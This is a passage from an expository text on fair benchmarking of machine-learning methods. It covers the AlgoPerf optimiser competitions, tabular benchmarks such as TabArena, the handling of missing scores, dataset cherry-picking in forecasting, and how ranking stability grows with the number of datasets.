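Shampoo accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together, whereas Adam scales each weight's update separately. An average speed-up can mislead. CASPR Adaptive had the third-highest even though its results counted on only half the workloads, because the calculation treats a run that misses its target as if it had succeeded just after time ran out.

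Under self-tuning, another version of Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned reduction of the learning rate, scored 0.85 against 0.82 for the baseline and trained about 8 per cent faster. The other submissions scored much lower. When Kasimbeg and colleagues entered the self-tuning winner under the external rules, it scored 0.48 and would have placed eighth. But on the seven workloads that both it and the externally tuned baseline could train, it was about 10 per cent faster and used one machine instead of five.

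No submission reached the target on all eight workloads, and five submissions were each fastest on at least one. Kasimbeg and colleagues removed the workloads one at a time to check how much the ranking depended on them. The winner changed only when they removed the molecule workload, which put Schedule-Free AdamW ahead of Shampoo by 0.81 to 0.77.

The reason is a third submission, CASPR Adaptive, which was so fast on the variant of the molecule workload that Schedule-Free AdamW took more than four times as long. Schedule-Free AdamW therefore lost its score on the original molecule workload as well, although it had trained that one successfully. Recomputing the scores from the published, rounded runtimes without CASPR Adaptive gives 0.807 for Schedule-Free AdamW and 0.801 for Shampoo. Rounding alone could reverse a gap this small, but the leader's advantage clearly depends on which other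 submissions took part, a weakness that mean ranks share.

### Cost and choice of workloads

The first competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors. Scoring one externally tuned submission took about 3,469 hours, or 145 days on a single machine. With the 20 trials in the original design, it would have taken an estimated 23,223 hours, more than two and a half years. Equal tuning at this scale is hard for a small research group, although Dahl and colleagues note that groups training very large language models routinely use far more computing time for their own experiments.

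The variants accounted for much of the work, but without them only CASPR Adaptive and one other submission would have swapped places. They may still have discouraged submitters from fitting their methods to the known workloads, though this effect can't be measured from the results. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended replacing the variants with one or two new workloads, shortening the time limits and cutting the number of studies from five to three.

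The workloads are also open to objection. The first competition had no language modelling or image generation. Dahl and colleagues add that popular networks developed alongside popular optimisers, so networks built to train with Adam train well with Adam. A benchmark of popular workloads may therefore favour established methods, and adding more workloads of the same kind would not correct this.

### The 2026 round

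Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, retested recent optimisers under the self-tuning rules. They added a language-modelling workload, moved to newer hardware, ran three studies and scored 13 submissions without using held-out variants. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568 and reached the target on six of the nine workloads. No submission reached the target on the ResNet50 workload.

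The runner-up, with a score of 0.519, was nominally AdEMAMix, a 2025 method that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Its submitters had set the slower average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but no workload required more than about 113,000. The slower average therefore had almost no effect, and the submission was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version of AdEMAMix that really used the slower average came twelfth, with 0.246.

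Muon, another recent optimiser, adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. One version scored 0.423 and another 0.285. They differed in software framework, settings, and how they divided the work among processors. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed these one at a time. Changing the settings alone changed the score by 0.086 to 0.109, depending on how the work was divided, so most of the 0.139 gap came from tuning.

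The ranking also depends on how strict the targets are. When the targets were 10 per cent easier, the real AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second, because it had narrowly missed several of the original targets. Schedule-Free AdamW fell from first to third, behind another version of itself. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found in 2026 that Muon does best in short language-model training runs but that two other optimisers overtake it in longer ones. Tests that use a single target or training length cannot show these changes in ranking.

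### What counts as equal effort

Researchers can equalise tuning in several ways, and the choice can change which method wins. In a separate experiment for the 2026 round, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings of each of four optimisers on all nine workloads. One was DiLoCo, which takes a large outer step after each series of ordinary steps. The score on each workload is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, so 2 means reaching it in half the time allowed. These scores are then averaged over the workloads. For runs that missed the target, the time is extrapolated from their progress.

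| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single setting for all nine workloads | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.583 |
| Best setting for each workload | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.279 | 1.403 |
| Median setting | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.427 | 0.000 |

NAdamW scores highest when each method must use one setting for every workload, while Muon scores highest by a wide margin when each method can use its best setting for each workload. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because only 1 per cent of its settings scored 0.2 or less, compared with 70 per cent for NAdamW and 85 per cent for AdEMAMix. At those rates, five random trials would all score 0.2 or less about one time in six for NAdamW and more than four times in ten for AdEMAMix.

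These results are useful to different users. Someone who can train a very large model only once needs a method that works with a standard setting. A company that trains the same network every week can run a hundred trials and should care about the best result it can reach. Kasimbeg and colleagues also provide a graph of the expected score against the number of trials, which is useful to both.

Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal compute either, because some methods take longer per step. Dahl and colleagues compared AdamW with SAM, an optimiser that takes 1.5 to 2 times as long per step. When they measured training in steps, SAM scored 0.73 and AdamW 0.60. When they measured it in time, SAM scored 0.12 and AdamW 0.60. The comparison by time put SAM at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its learning-rate schedule had been planned for a fixed number of steps.

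A trial count also leaves out the work that went into choosing the search space. In the experiment with four optimisers, each method had 100 trials, but the highest learning rate in the search range was 500 times the lowest for NAdamW, 1,000 times for Muon, and only about 3 times for DiLoCo's inner steps. Someone had already found out where DiLoCo works well, so its trials started much closer to a good setting, which probably explains part of its low failure rate.

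## Tabular data: from 179 classifiers to TabArena

AlgoPerf's organisers fixed the tuning rules before anyone entered, but researchers on tabular data argued for years about which method was best and only gradually noticed how many conditions they had left unequal. A tabular dataset has a row for each case, such as a bank customer, and a column for each feature, and the task is to predict one column from the others. The argument has centred on two tree methods. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random variation of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks were long the main rivals to these tree methods.

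### Random forests in first place

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, ran 179 classification programs from 17 families on 121 datasets, mostly from the UCI repository. They concluded that random forests were clearly the best family, with three of the five best programs. Support vector machines, which maximize the margin between classes, came next with four of the top ten.

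The top two places went to two programs for the same algorithm, one of which trains its trees in parallel. The gap between them shows how much results can differ under identical treatments, as in Mercer and Hall's uniformly treated wheat. Paired t-tests compared the winner with each of the nine programs behind it, apparently without a correction for the number of tests, and found no significant difference for the first seven. Under the Nemenyi test, with 179 methods and 121 datasets, two mean ranks would have to be about 30 places apart to differ significantly.

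Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, criticized how the 179-classifier study scored its methods. The study had no held-out test set, so it used some of the same data to choose a method's settings and to score it. It also left out runs that ended in an error, so a program that crashes on a hard dataset can get a better average than one that finishes and scores badly. This is a form of the incomplete-table problem. They added that the study's own tests did not show random forests to be significantly more accurate than support vector machines or neural networks.

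In the same year Wainer (2016), whose Bradley–Terry analysis was described earlier, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*. He kept the original data except for six datasets with fewer than 100 cases, and ran one program for each of 14 families. He cut every dataset in half, chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation inside one half, trained on that whole half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. No test case could influence the settings. He also tried to limit the search to 24 training steps per method, whereas the 2014 study had left many programs at their default settings.

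| Method | Mean rank | Datasets on which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.04 | 36 |
| Support vector machine (Gaussian kernel) | 3.36 | 24 |
| Gradient boosting | 3.41 | 25 |
| Neural network | 4.88 | 13 |

The first three did not differ significantly in the Nemenyi test, and each was significantly better than the neural network. Gradient boosting was in the leading group, although it had been missing from the 2014 ranking because its program failed on problems with more than two classes.

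Wainer counted two methods as practically equal if their error rates differed by less than 1.12 percentage points, the typical change in a good classifier's error rate when the training and test halves of a dataset are swapped. The probability of practical equality was 0.83 for random forests and support vector machines, 0.74 for random forests and gradient boosting, and 0.64 for support vector machines and gradient boosting. With half the margin, these probabilities fell to 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. The margin describes noise on a single dataset. A method that was one point better on every dataset would fall within it and still be worth having, even though a user with one dataset could hardly notice the advantage.

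So random forests were still among the best methods, but the rerun did not support the claim that they were clearly the best. The rerun also had a weakness in how it gave every method a two-class problem. Wainer sorted the classes of 65 datasets by name and assigned them alternately to the two sides. For letters of the alphabet, this would put A, C and E against B, D and F, a distinction with no practical use. He treated the datasets as a sample of real-world problems, but many of them no longer were after this step.

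### How 1,053 datasets became 51

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to check the datasets themselves on a large scale. It collected every dataset from 13 earlier benchmark studies, which gave 1,053 different names. Two of the co-authors reviewed them by hand and kept 51. They stopped checking a dataset at the first clear reason to reject it, so the number of rejections for each reason depends partly on which reason they noticed first.

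| Reason for rejection | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Another version of a dataset already in the collection | 254 datasets, including 118 made from physics equations and 62 from one family of artificial functions |
| Too small, with fewer than 500 training rows | Many textbook and tutorial examples; of 142 with a known date, only four appeared after 2010 |
| Not originally a table | Features from images, sound or text, including at least 16 sets of handwritten digits or letters |
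| No real prediction task | Simulated data, surveys, and data for scientific discovery |
| Poor quality or unsuitable licence | Tables whose preprocessing leaked the answer, and many good datasets from the competition site Kaggle |
| A random split would be wrong | 68 of the last 119 datasets |

The final check was whether the rows are interchangeable. If a shop wants to forecast next week's sales, for example, a random split lets the method train on days after the ones it has to predict. Earlier benchmarks had used random splits on such data.

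Nine of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18, a standard collection, met the criteria, as did 39 of the 300 in TALENT, a larger benchmark. Grinsztajn and colleagues had asked why trees still outperform deep learning on tables, and 12 of the 47 datasets in their benchmark qualified. The earlier studies therefore had few blocks of the sort that a user with an ordinary business or medical table would care about, though this doesn't mean that their conclusions were wrong.

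The curators also found that benchmarks used the same dataset name and source with different preprocessing, different features or even a different target column. Some had turned a problem with many classes into a two-class one. Part of the confusion came from OpenML, a public repository that numbers successive uploads under one name as versions. A later version may be a different table rather than an improved copy of the earlier one. If one paper reports 85 per cent and another reports 88 on different tables with the same name, the scores don't belong to the same block, so subtracting them does not cancel the dataset effect. Erickson and colleagues conclude that comparisons of this kind across benchmarks were often invalid.

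### Equal conditions inside each dataset

The 51 datasets comprise 38 classification and 13 regression problems, with between 748 and 150,000 rows each. Every method gets the same splits. For datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, the organisers repeat three-fold cross-validation ten times, which makes 30 splits. Larger datasets get three repeats, or nine splits, because results vary less by chance when there are more rows. Seventeen datasets have fewer than 2,500 rows, so there are 17 × 30 + 34 × 9 = 816 splits in total.

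There are still 51 blocks, one for each dataset. According to *Thinking in Depth* (2026), TabArena currently ranks the methods within each split, averages the ranks within each dataset, and weights all datasets equally. To estimate uncertainty, it refits the ratings on 200 bootstrap samples of the datasets.

Within the training part of each split, each method is run with its default settings and 200 random configurations. Eight-fold cross-validation picks the best configuration without using the test data. For most methods, the eight models from the cross-validation then make the final predictions together.

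The organisers got many of the search spaces from the methods' developers, and ran their own experiments to find good ones for the main tree methods. This partly evens out the expertise behind each method, which an equal number of trials cannot do. Each configuration has a limit of one hour per split. Fewer than 1 per cent reached it, but only because the neural networks TabM and ModernNCA ran on graphics processors. On ordinary processors, about 16 per cent of their runs would have been cut short. One tree method, the explainable boosting machine, ignored the limit because of an error, which the organisers reported, but they did not rerun the method.

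The first round trained about 25 million models and took about 15 years of computing time. A researcher with a new method can use TabArena-Lite, which has one split for each of the 51 datasets, a sixteenth of the full number, and gave similar results. According to the variance formula for blocked comparisons, it is better to cut repetitions than datasets.

### How the conditions moved the ranking

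TabArena evaluates each method in up to three forms, with default settings, with the best configuration, and as an ensemble that combines the predictions of several configurations using weights chosen on validation data. The table gives their Elo ratings in the 2025 paper, on a scale that sets the default random forest at 1,000.

| Method | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
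| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 |
| LightGBM | Gradient boosting | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | Gradient boosting | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| XGBoost | Gradient boosting | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |

CatBoost leads in the first two columns but comes fourth in the last, behind three methods that would rank below it without ensembling. RealMLP gains 220 points from ensembling, so its ensemble should beat its single best configuration about 78 per cent of the time. CatBoost gains only 14 points. Averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes, and neural networks with different settings probably differ more than CatBoost models do.

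With the same datasets, splits and trained models, a study that stopped at tuning would have reported a win for trees, and one that also ensembled the tuned models would have reported a win for neural networks. Erickson and colleagues prefer the last column because they want to measure each method at its best. But for every 1,000 rows, the RealMLP ensemble took a median of about 6,560 seconds to train and 10 seconds to predict. Tuned CatBoost predicted the same number of rows in 0.08 seconds, and CatBoost with default settings trained in 7. A bank that has to score a card payment while the customer waits may well prefer to compare methods by the middle column, or the first.

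The method of choosing settings also affected the results. Nine of the 13 earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison used holdout validation, which sets aside one part of the training data and judges every configuration on it. When Erickson and colleagues simulated holdout with their stored results, every method did much worse than with eight-fold validation, and the ranking shifted towards methods that already contain an ensemble, such as TabM. Eight-fold validation gives every method the benefit of averaging eight models, while under holdout only the methods that average internally keep that benefit.

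In TabArena, the tuned and ensembled random forest trails the equivalent CatBoost by 288 points, so CatBoost should win about 84 per cent of their comparisons. In the 2016 rerun, random forests and gradient boosting were level. Several differences between the two studies may explain the change, but neither study separates their effects. CatBoost and LightGBM are newer than the gradient-boosting program in the 2016 rerun, and TabArena uses larger datasets, tries 200 configurations in its search, and scores probabilities or rankings instead of counting errors.

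TabArena's Friedman and Nemenyi tests found no clear winner in the long-running dispute between trees and neural networks. The leading group, whose methods did not differ significantly from one another, always included at least one of each. Erickson and colleagues call the contest a false dichotomy because an ensemble of all the models, simulated from the stored predictions, beat every individual method. The highest-rated methods did not always get the most weight in the ensemble.

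### When a method cannot run on every dataset

The 2025 comparison also included tabular foundation models, which are trained once, often on millions of artificial tables. For a new table, such a model takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the remaining ones without further training. The early models had strict limits. TabPFNv2 accepts up to 10,000 training rows, 500 features and 10 classes, so it could run on 33 of the 51 datasets. TabICL accepts up to 100,000 rows and 500 features but only classifies, so it could run on 36. Statisticians call a block, here a dataset, incomplete when some of the methods are missing from it.

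In a hypothetical comparison, method A can run only on small tables, while method B and a simple default, C, can run on tables of any size. The scores are percentages of correct predictions.

| | Small 1 | Small 2 | Small 3 | Large 1 | Large 2 | Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 78 | – | – | – |
| B | 88 | 82 | 76 | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| C | 85 | 79 | 73 | 89 | 83 | 77 |

The simplest solution is to compare the methods only on the datasets they share. A then beats B by 2 points on all three. This comparison is blocked, but it leaves out large tables, and a reader who sees only "A beats B" may try A on a table it can't handle.

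The shared datasets can also be unrepresentative. Under the limits in TabArena's list of datasets, 26 of the 51 suit both TabPFNv2 and TabICL, seven suit only TabPFNv2, ten suit only TabICL, and eight suit neither. A direct comparison of the two therefore leaves out almost half the benchmark. The 26 that remain are all classification problems, and none has more than 12,684 rows. Adding another method with its own limits could shrink the shared set further.

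Where a method can't run, the public leaderboard instead gives it the score of the default random forest, which Erickson and colleagues chose because it is fast and weak enough to act as a penalty without being absurd. In the example, A would take C's scores on the large tables. Its average would become 83.5 against 84.0 for B, so B would move ahead, which would mislead a reader with a small table. The choice of substitute also matters. If C were a better default method that scored 91, 85 and 79 on the large tables, A's average would be 84.5 and A would lead again, although nobody had run it on any more tables.

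Filling in missing scores had a large effect on TabPFNv2. In the filled-in 2025 table, its ensemble came first on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but had a mean rank of 14.9 among 44 entries and an Elo rating of 1,414. TabPFNv2 did not run on 18 of the 51 datasets and was given the random forest's score on those. The random forest's own mean rank was 33.1. If its mean rank was about the same on those 18, TabPFNv2 had a mean rank of roughly 5 on the 33 datasets where it ran, while RealMLP, the leader, had 8.5 over all 51. On the 33 datasets alone, TabPFNv2 outperformed the other methods by a wide margin.

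Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings can also be computed without filling the gaps. The consultancy AIMultiple did this in its test of tabular models, rating the model Mitra only on the 12 datasets within Mitra's 10,000-row limit, and called this fair. It is fair if Mitra would do about as well, relative to its rivals, on the datasets it missed. The ratings depend on this assumption because they give each method one strength for all datasets. In the example, A beat every method it was compared with, so it ranks first, as it does on the shared datasets.

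Some experiments have gaps on purpose. If a researcher can't afford to run every method on every dataset, a balanced incomplete design runs the same number of methods on each dataset, runs each method on the same number of datasets, and makes each pair of methods meet equally often. The Durbin test extends the Friedman test to this design. If there are t methods, k of them run on each dataset, each method runs on r datasets, and R is the sum of a method's ranks, then

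D = 12(t−1) / (rt(k−1)(k+1)) × sum of (R − r(k+1)/2)²

When every method runs on every dataset, k equals t and the formula gives the Friedman statistic.

A balanced design can still mislead if the gaps are not assigned at random. Suppose three methods, A, B and C, are compared on nine datasets, with two methods run on each. A beats B on three small tables and C on three other small tables, and B beats C on three large tables. The design is balanced because each method runs six times and each pair is compared three times. The rank sums are 6, 9 and 12, so D is 8.0, above the 5 per cent threshold of 5.99. The difference is significant and A ranks first, but A was never run on a large table. The datasets each method skips have to be chosen at random, just as Fisher randomised which fertiliser went on which plot.

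TabArena's gaps depend on the size and type of the dataset, so they are neither balanced nor random, and the Durbin test does not apply. No method of handling the gaps can recover the score of a program that cannot run. The clearest report for a table like the one above would give one result for small tables, another for large ones, and a note that A does not run on the large ones. Erickson and colleagues do much of this by publishing separate rankings for the two subsets. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the percentage of each competitor's results that are substitutes, which is also useful.

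### The leaderboard in late 2026

By October 2026 the gaps had mostly closed at the top of the ranking, because newer foundation models accept larger datasets and do regression. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full ranking of 99 entries, with its own model in 11th place. The table shows a selection of these entries. A method's improvability is the percentage by which the lowest error on each dataset is below the method's own error, averaged over datasets, so smaller is better.

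| Place | Entry | Elo | Mean rank | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 6.2 | 4.4% |
| 2 | LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 6.5 | 3.3% |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 9.2 | 7.6% |
| 9 | Mitra-v2 | 1,761 | 13.2 | 8.4% |
| 11 | TabAbax | 1,676 | 17.7 | 11.1% |
| 16 | TabICLv2 | 1,561 | 25.4 | 12.5% |
| 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,476 | 32.5 | 15.1% |
| 25 | LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 38.7 | 17.1% |
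| 74 | Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 1,173 | 63.5 | 22.7% |
| 92 | Random forest, default | 1,000 | 79.2 | 28.0% |

Foundation models hold the top 20 places, and the top 14 were not tuned on the individual datasets. The unequal tuning budgets seem to favour lower-ranked methods such as LightGBM, which was tuned over 200 configurations on every split, but much of a foundation model's tuning happens before the benchmark starts. Cheng and colleagues used about 2,700 to 3,500 GPU hours for pretraining alone. Users who download the finished model don't have to repeat this, so the comparison is reasonable for them, but it is less informative about which approach makes the best use of a given amount of computing.

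The table still includes the substitute scores, so on the 13 regression datasets six models, including the original TabICL, have exactly the default random forest's rating of 1,000 and its mean rank of 76.3. One of the six, FTFM, is 20th overall with a mean rank of 31.7. Without the regression datasets, its mean rank on the 38 classification datasets is about 16. TabAbax is nine places higher overall, but its mean rank on the classification datasets is about 20 by the same calculation. Someone who only needs a classifier should therefore use the classification ranking instead of the overall one.

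Several developers have announced first-place results. On 16 September, a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026), put LimiX-2 at the top with a rating of 1,935. In the same month, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that TabPFN-3.5-Thinking led all five of its TabArena rankings. NVIDIA (2026) announced Kumo-Tabular on 29 September. Amazon's 10 November announcement, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026), stated that Mitra-v2 leads the benchmark's single-model field, although its default version is ninth in the table above.

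These claims can differ even if every calculation is correct, because the developers published at different dates, entered different versions and chose different competitors. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, for instance, is not among the 99 entries of Cheng and colleagues. The pool in *Thinking in Depth* has 37 methods, and the one in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* has 68. Elo ratings depend on the pool, as the decision-tree example showed, so a 1,935 from one paper cannot be compared with a 1,957 from another. Even within one table the order depends on the measure, since LimiX-2 has a lower improvability than Kumo-Tabular. The top two are nine points apart, and their confidence intervals extend more than 80 points on either side.

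### Criticism

The people who run TabArena also build some of the competing models, as stated in the 2025 paper's competing interests. David Holzmüller, who co-led the choice of models, co-authored RealMLP and TabICL. Lennart Purucker, who co-led the choice of datasets, co-authored TabPFNv2 with Frank Hutter. Hutter is affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. Erickson and Purucker also develop AutoGluon, the benchmark's reference pipeline, and the benchmark's code is in AutoGluon's *TabArena* repository. Since then, Holzmüller has co-authored *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), and Erickson has co-authored *Mitra* (Zhang, Robinson and colleagues, 2025).

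In the 2025 results RealMLP had the highest rating and TabPFNv2 led on small tables, so the conflict of interest is not just theoretical. An organiser could help a model without altering its scores, through the search spaces, the size limits or the substitute for missing results. Nearly two thirds of the datasets fall within TabPFNv2's limits. However, the curators report that they excluded no dataset solely for being too large, and the substitute scores hurt TabPFNv2's results badly. They have published the code and their notes on every dataset, and they invite challenges. The two top models in October 2026 come from NVIDIA and from a Chinese company working with Tsinghua University. These results show no sign that the organisers bent the rules, but outside curators would make the benchmark easier to trust.

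A second difficulty is that everything is published, so any developer can run a new model on all 51 datasets, change it and run it again. Cheng and colleagues, for example, credit 228 points of TabAbax's rating on regression to their improved artificial training data. Measuring such effects is good practice, but a team that tries many versions and releases the one with the highest rating has tuned on the test data, as the metric-learning researchers did. Training only on artificial tables does not prevent this, and neither does the careful validation inside each split, because the team chooses the version afterwards, from the test results.

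The strict curation also left TabArena with few blocks, only 51 datasets. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tried to find out which kinds of table suit which kinds of method. They checked the performance gaps between methods against hundreds of properties of the datasets, such as size, missing values and correlations between columns. After correction for the number of tests, no property explained the gap between neural networks and trees. One was associated with the gap between foundation models and the rest, but it did not help predict which family would do better on a dataset left out of the analysis.

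The only useful association was between two foundation models' relative performance and redundancy among columns. TabICLv2 tended to do better than TabPFN-2.6 where columns repeat each other's information, and worse where they don't. Experiments with added columns supported this. The interaction between method and dataset may be too irregular for simple properties to capture, or, as Herre and colleagues also suggest, 51 datasets may be too few to reveal it. They describe a trade-off in which TabArena evaluates fewer datasets than its predecessors, but more carefully.

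The restriction to interchangeable rows excludes much of what companies do with tables, including any task that predicts the future from the past. BeyondArena, a follow-up benchmark, has 142 datasets, some split by date or group and 27 with more than 100,000 rows. Cheng and colleagues give results for both benchmarks. On TabArena's classification datasets, their figures imply a mean rank of about 26 out of 99 for TabICLv2 and 41 for the CatBoost ensemble. On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, the mean ranks are 18.4 and 18.7 out of 41, so TabICLv2's lead almost disappears. BeyondArena also contains some substitute scores, which may account for part of the change.

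## Which datasets, and how many: forecasting and tables with text

TabArena tested every method on the same 51 datasets, but the choice of datasets can change a ranking even when all other conditions are equal. Time-series forecasting shows the size of this effect, because papers in that field usually report results on only a few datasets. A 2026 collection of tables containing text is large enough to show how quickly a ranking stabilises as datasets are added, and how much it depends on the kind of table.

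### Making a forecasting method look best

A forecasting method predicts the next values of a series, such as monthly tourist numbers, from the earlier ones. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how easily a researcher could make a method look best by choosing which datasets to report. They compared 13 methods, of which seven were classical, such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, and six were neural networks. They report using 13 datasets, but their table lists 14, with some collections split into monthly, quarterly and yearly series.

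For each method, they searched for the subsets of one to six datasets on which it ranked best by percentage error. Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets. The table gives their percentages of methods as counts.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
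| 6 | about 4 of 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) |

The "about 4" comes from their statement that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming a wrong winner by about 40 per cent. With six datasets, though, most methods can still reach the top three.

Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could still report either one as the best method on five carefully chosen datasets, and TCN on six. On those subsets, both ranked above NHITS, a network that tied with exponential smoothing for the best median rank across all the datasets. Exponential smoothing ranked more consistently than NHITS, except on one dataset, where it came 12th.

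These figures show what a researcher could do by searching for a favorable subset, not what usually happens. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first on even one of these subsets. If there is only one such subset, someone picking four datasets at random would rarely find it. But a researcher who can choose from hundreds of public datasets, rather than 13, has far more subsets to try, so the shares could be higher.

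Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), who maintain a collection of datasets for classifying time series, showed the same problem with a deliberately bad idea in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. They wrote part of a fictional paper about a new way to measure the distance between two series. The baseline gives each test series the class of the most similar training series. The "new" method does the same after discarding the first quarter of every series. On 20 datasets they chose, it had a lower error rate every time, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. A sign test on these 20 wins gives a p-value of about two in a million.

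The method cut the error rate by at least one point on only 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive. On a dataset of medical images it raised the error rate by 23 points. Every comparison in the fictional paper was properly paired, with the same splits and the same classifier. The only fault was that the datasets were chosen based on the results, which no significance test on the reported scores can detect. For several years the archive's maintainers asked users to promise informally to test on every dataset, but some users still reported only a subset.

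Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, suspect that researchers sometimes drop datasets after seeing disappointing results, mostly without meaning to cheat. They argue for setting the rules for including datasets beforehand, as clinical trials do for patients. According to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), most studies of methods on real data use only one or a few datasets, and most share datasets with other studies. If several papers find that a method works on the same four datasets, they provide much less evidence than the number of papers suggests.

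### How a ranking settles as datasets accumulate

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) tests how many blocks, here variables to forecast, a stable ranking needs. It starts from a benchmark of 190 variables and draws 20 random subsets at each size from 10 to 190. With 10 to 40 variables, about the size of most earlier benchmarks of this kind, the methods' score ranges overlapped heavily and the methods' ranking could change substantially from one subset to another. The ranking became more stable as the subsets grew.

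Some of that steadiness comes from overlap between the subsets. Any two subsets of 180 variables out of 190 share at least 170, so they would agree even if 190 variables were far too few. *STRABLE* (2026) uses a fairer check for tables with text, comparing subsets that have no datasets in common.

The benchmark has 108 tables with columns such as names, product codes, categories and free text. Its developers ran 445 pipelines on them. Most pipelines combine an encoder, which turns text into numbers, with a learning algorithm that makes the prediction. Others take the raw table directly. To compare two rankings of the pipelines, the developers use Kendall's tau:

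tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that the two rankings order differently)

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The analysis treats the tables as independent random draws from a population. Each pipeline has a true average score over that population, and ranking the pipelines by these averages gives the order that an unlimited number of tables would produce. Nobody can observe that ranking, but the rankings from two separate halves of the benchmark can be compared. With 54 tables in each half, tau was about 0.86, so about 7 per cent of the pairs of pipelines changed order.

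Two benchmarks disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the unlimited ranking, because both contain chance errors. Suppose pipeline A is truly better than B, and a benchmark of a given size puts them in the right order with probability p. The chance that it disagrees with the unlimited ranking is 1 − p. Two such benchmarks disagree with each other when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability

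2p(1 − p)

The probability that two benchmarks disagree, 2p(1 − p), is 2p times the probability that one benchmark is wrong, 1 − p. This ratio is always between 1 and 2. If p is 0.95, one benchmark is wrong about the pair 5 per cent of the time, and two benchmarks disagree 9.5 per cent of the time. If A and B are nearly equal and p is only 0.6, one benchmark is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and two disagree 48 per cent of the time.

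Most of the disagreement comes from nearly equal pairs, so the overall ratio is well below 2. The developers calculate it as the square root of 2, about 1.41, which matches their measurements. They fit a curve to the agreement between subsets of up to 54 tables and extend it to 108, where two benchmarks should agree at about 0.90. Dividing the shortfall of 0.10 by 1.41 gives 0.07, so one benchmark should agree with the unlimited ranking at about 0.93. The extreme ratios of 1 and 2 give 0.90 and 0.95.

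| Tables | Estimated agreement with the unlimited ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.863 | 6.9% |
| 54 | 0.903 | 4.9% |
| 108 | 0.931 | 3.5% |

With 445 pipelines there are 98,790 pairs, so 3.5 per cent is about 3,460 pairs. Each doubling of the number of tables divides the share of wrong pairs by about 1.41. If that rate continued, halving the 3.5 per cent would take 432 tables. In theory the errors disappear faster once there are enough tables to separate even the closest pair, but some pairs among the 445 pipelines are probably almost identical.

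Finding the best pipeline takes no more tables than ranking all the pipelines, and often far fewer, because only comparisons with the best one matter. The pipeline that is hardest to rule out is not always the runner-up. In an example from *STRABLE*, the runner-up trails the best pipeline by 0.05 and does well and badly on the same tables. A weaker pipeline trails by 0.20, but its gap to the best varies five times as much from table to table. Its ratio of gap to variation is therefore lower, at 0.04 against 0.05 on the same scale, so showing reliably that it is worse than the best takes about 1.6 times as many tables as for the runner-up.

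### On average over which population

The 0.93 depends on the assumption that the tables are random draws, but the developers picked them by hand from 33 public sources. They required at least two text columns and 500 rows, and looked for data that providers such as the World Bank and the US Food and Drug Administration had published with its text intact. Health and economics account for 56 of the 108 tables, and the 18 infrastructure tables come from only two sources. Some of the developers also build competing models, including TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6.

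Splitting the collection at random cannot show what the collectors left out. Both halves contain the same mix of sources and subjects, so they may agree more closely than two benchmarks that different teams assembled separately. The 0.93 is a sound estimate of how closely the ranking matches one based on unlimited tables of the same kind in the same proportions.

The developers compared each field's ranking with the overall one to check whether the ranking depends on the field. Because each field has few tables, they also drew 200 random groups of tables of the same size as each field. Only food, with six tables and a tau of 0.27, agreed less with the overall ranking than such a group normally would. The check could miss moderate differences, because random groups of four to ten tables vary widely in how well they agree with the overall ranking.

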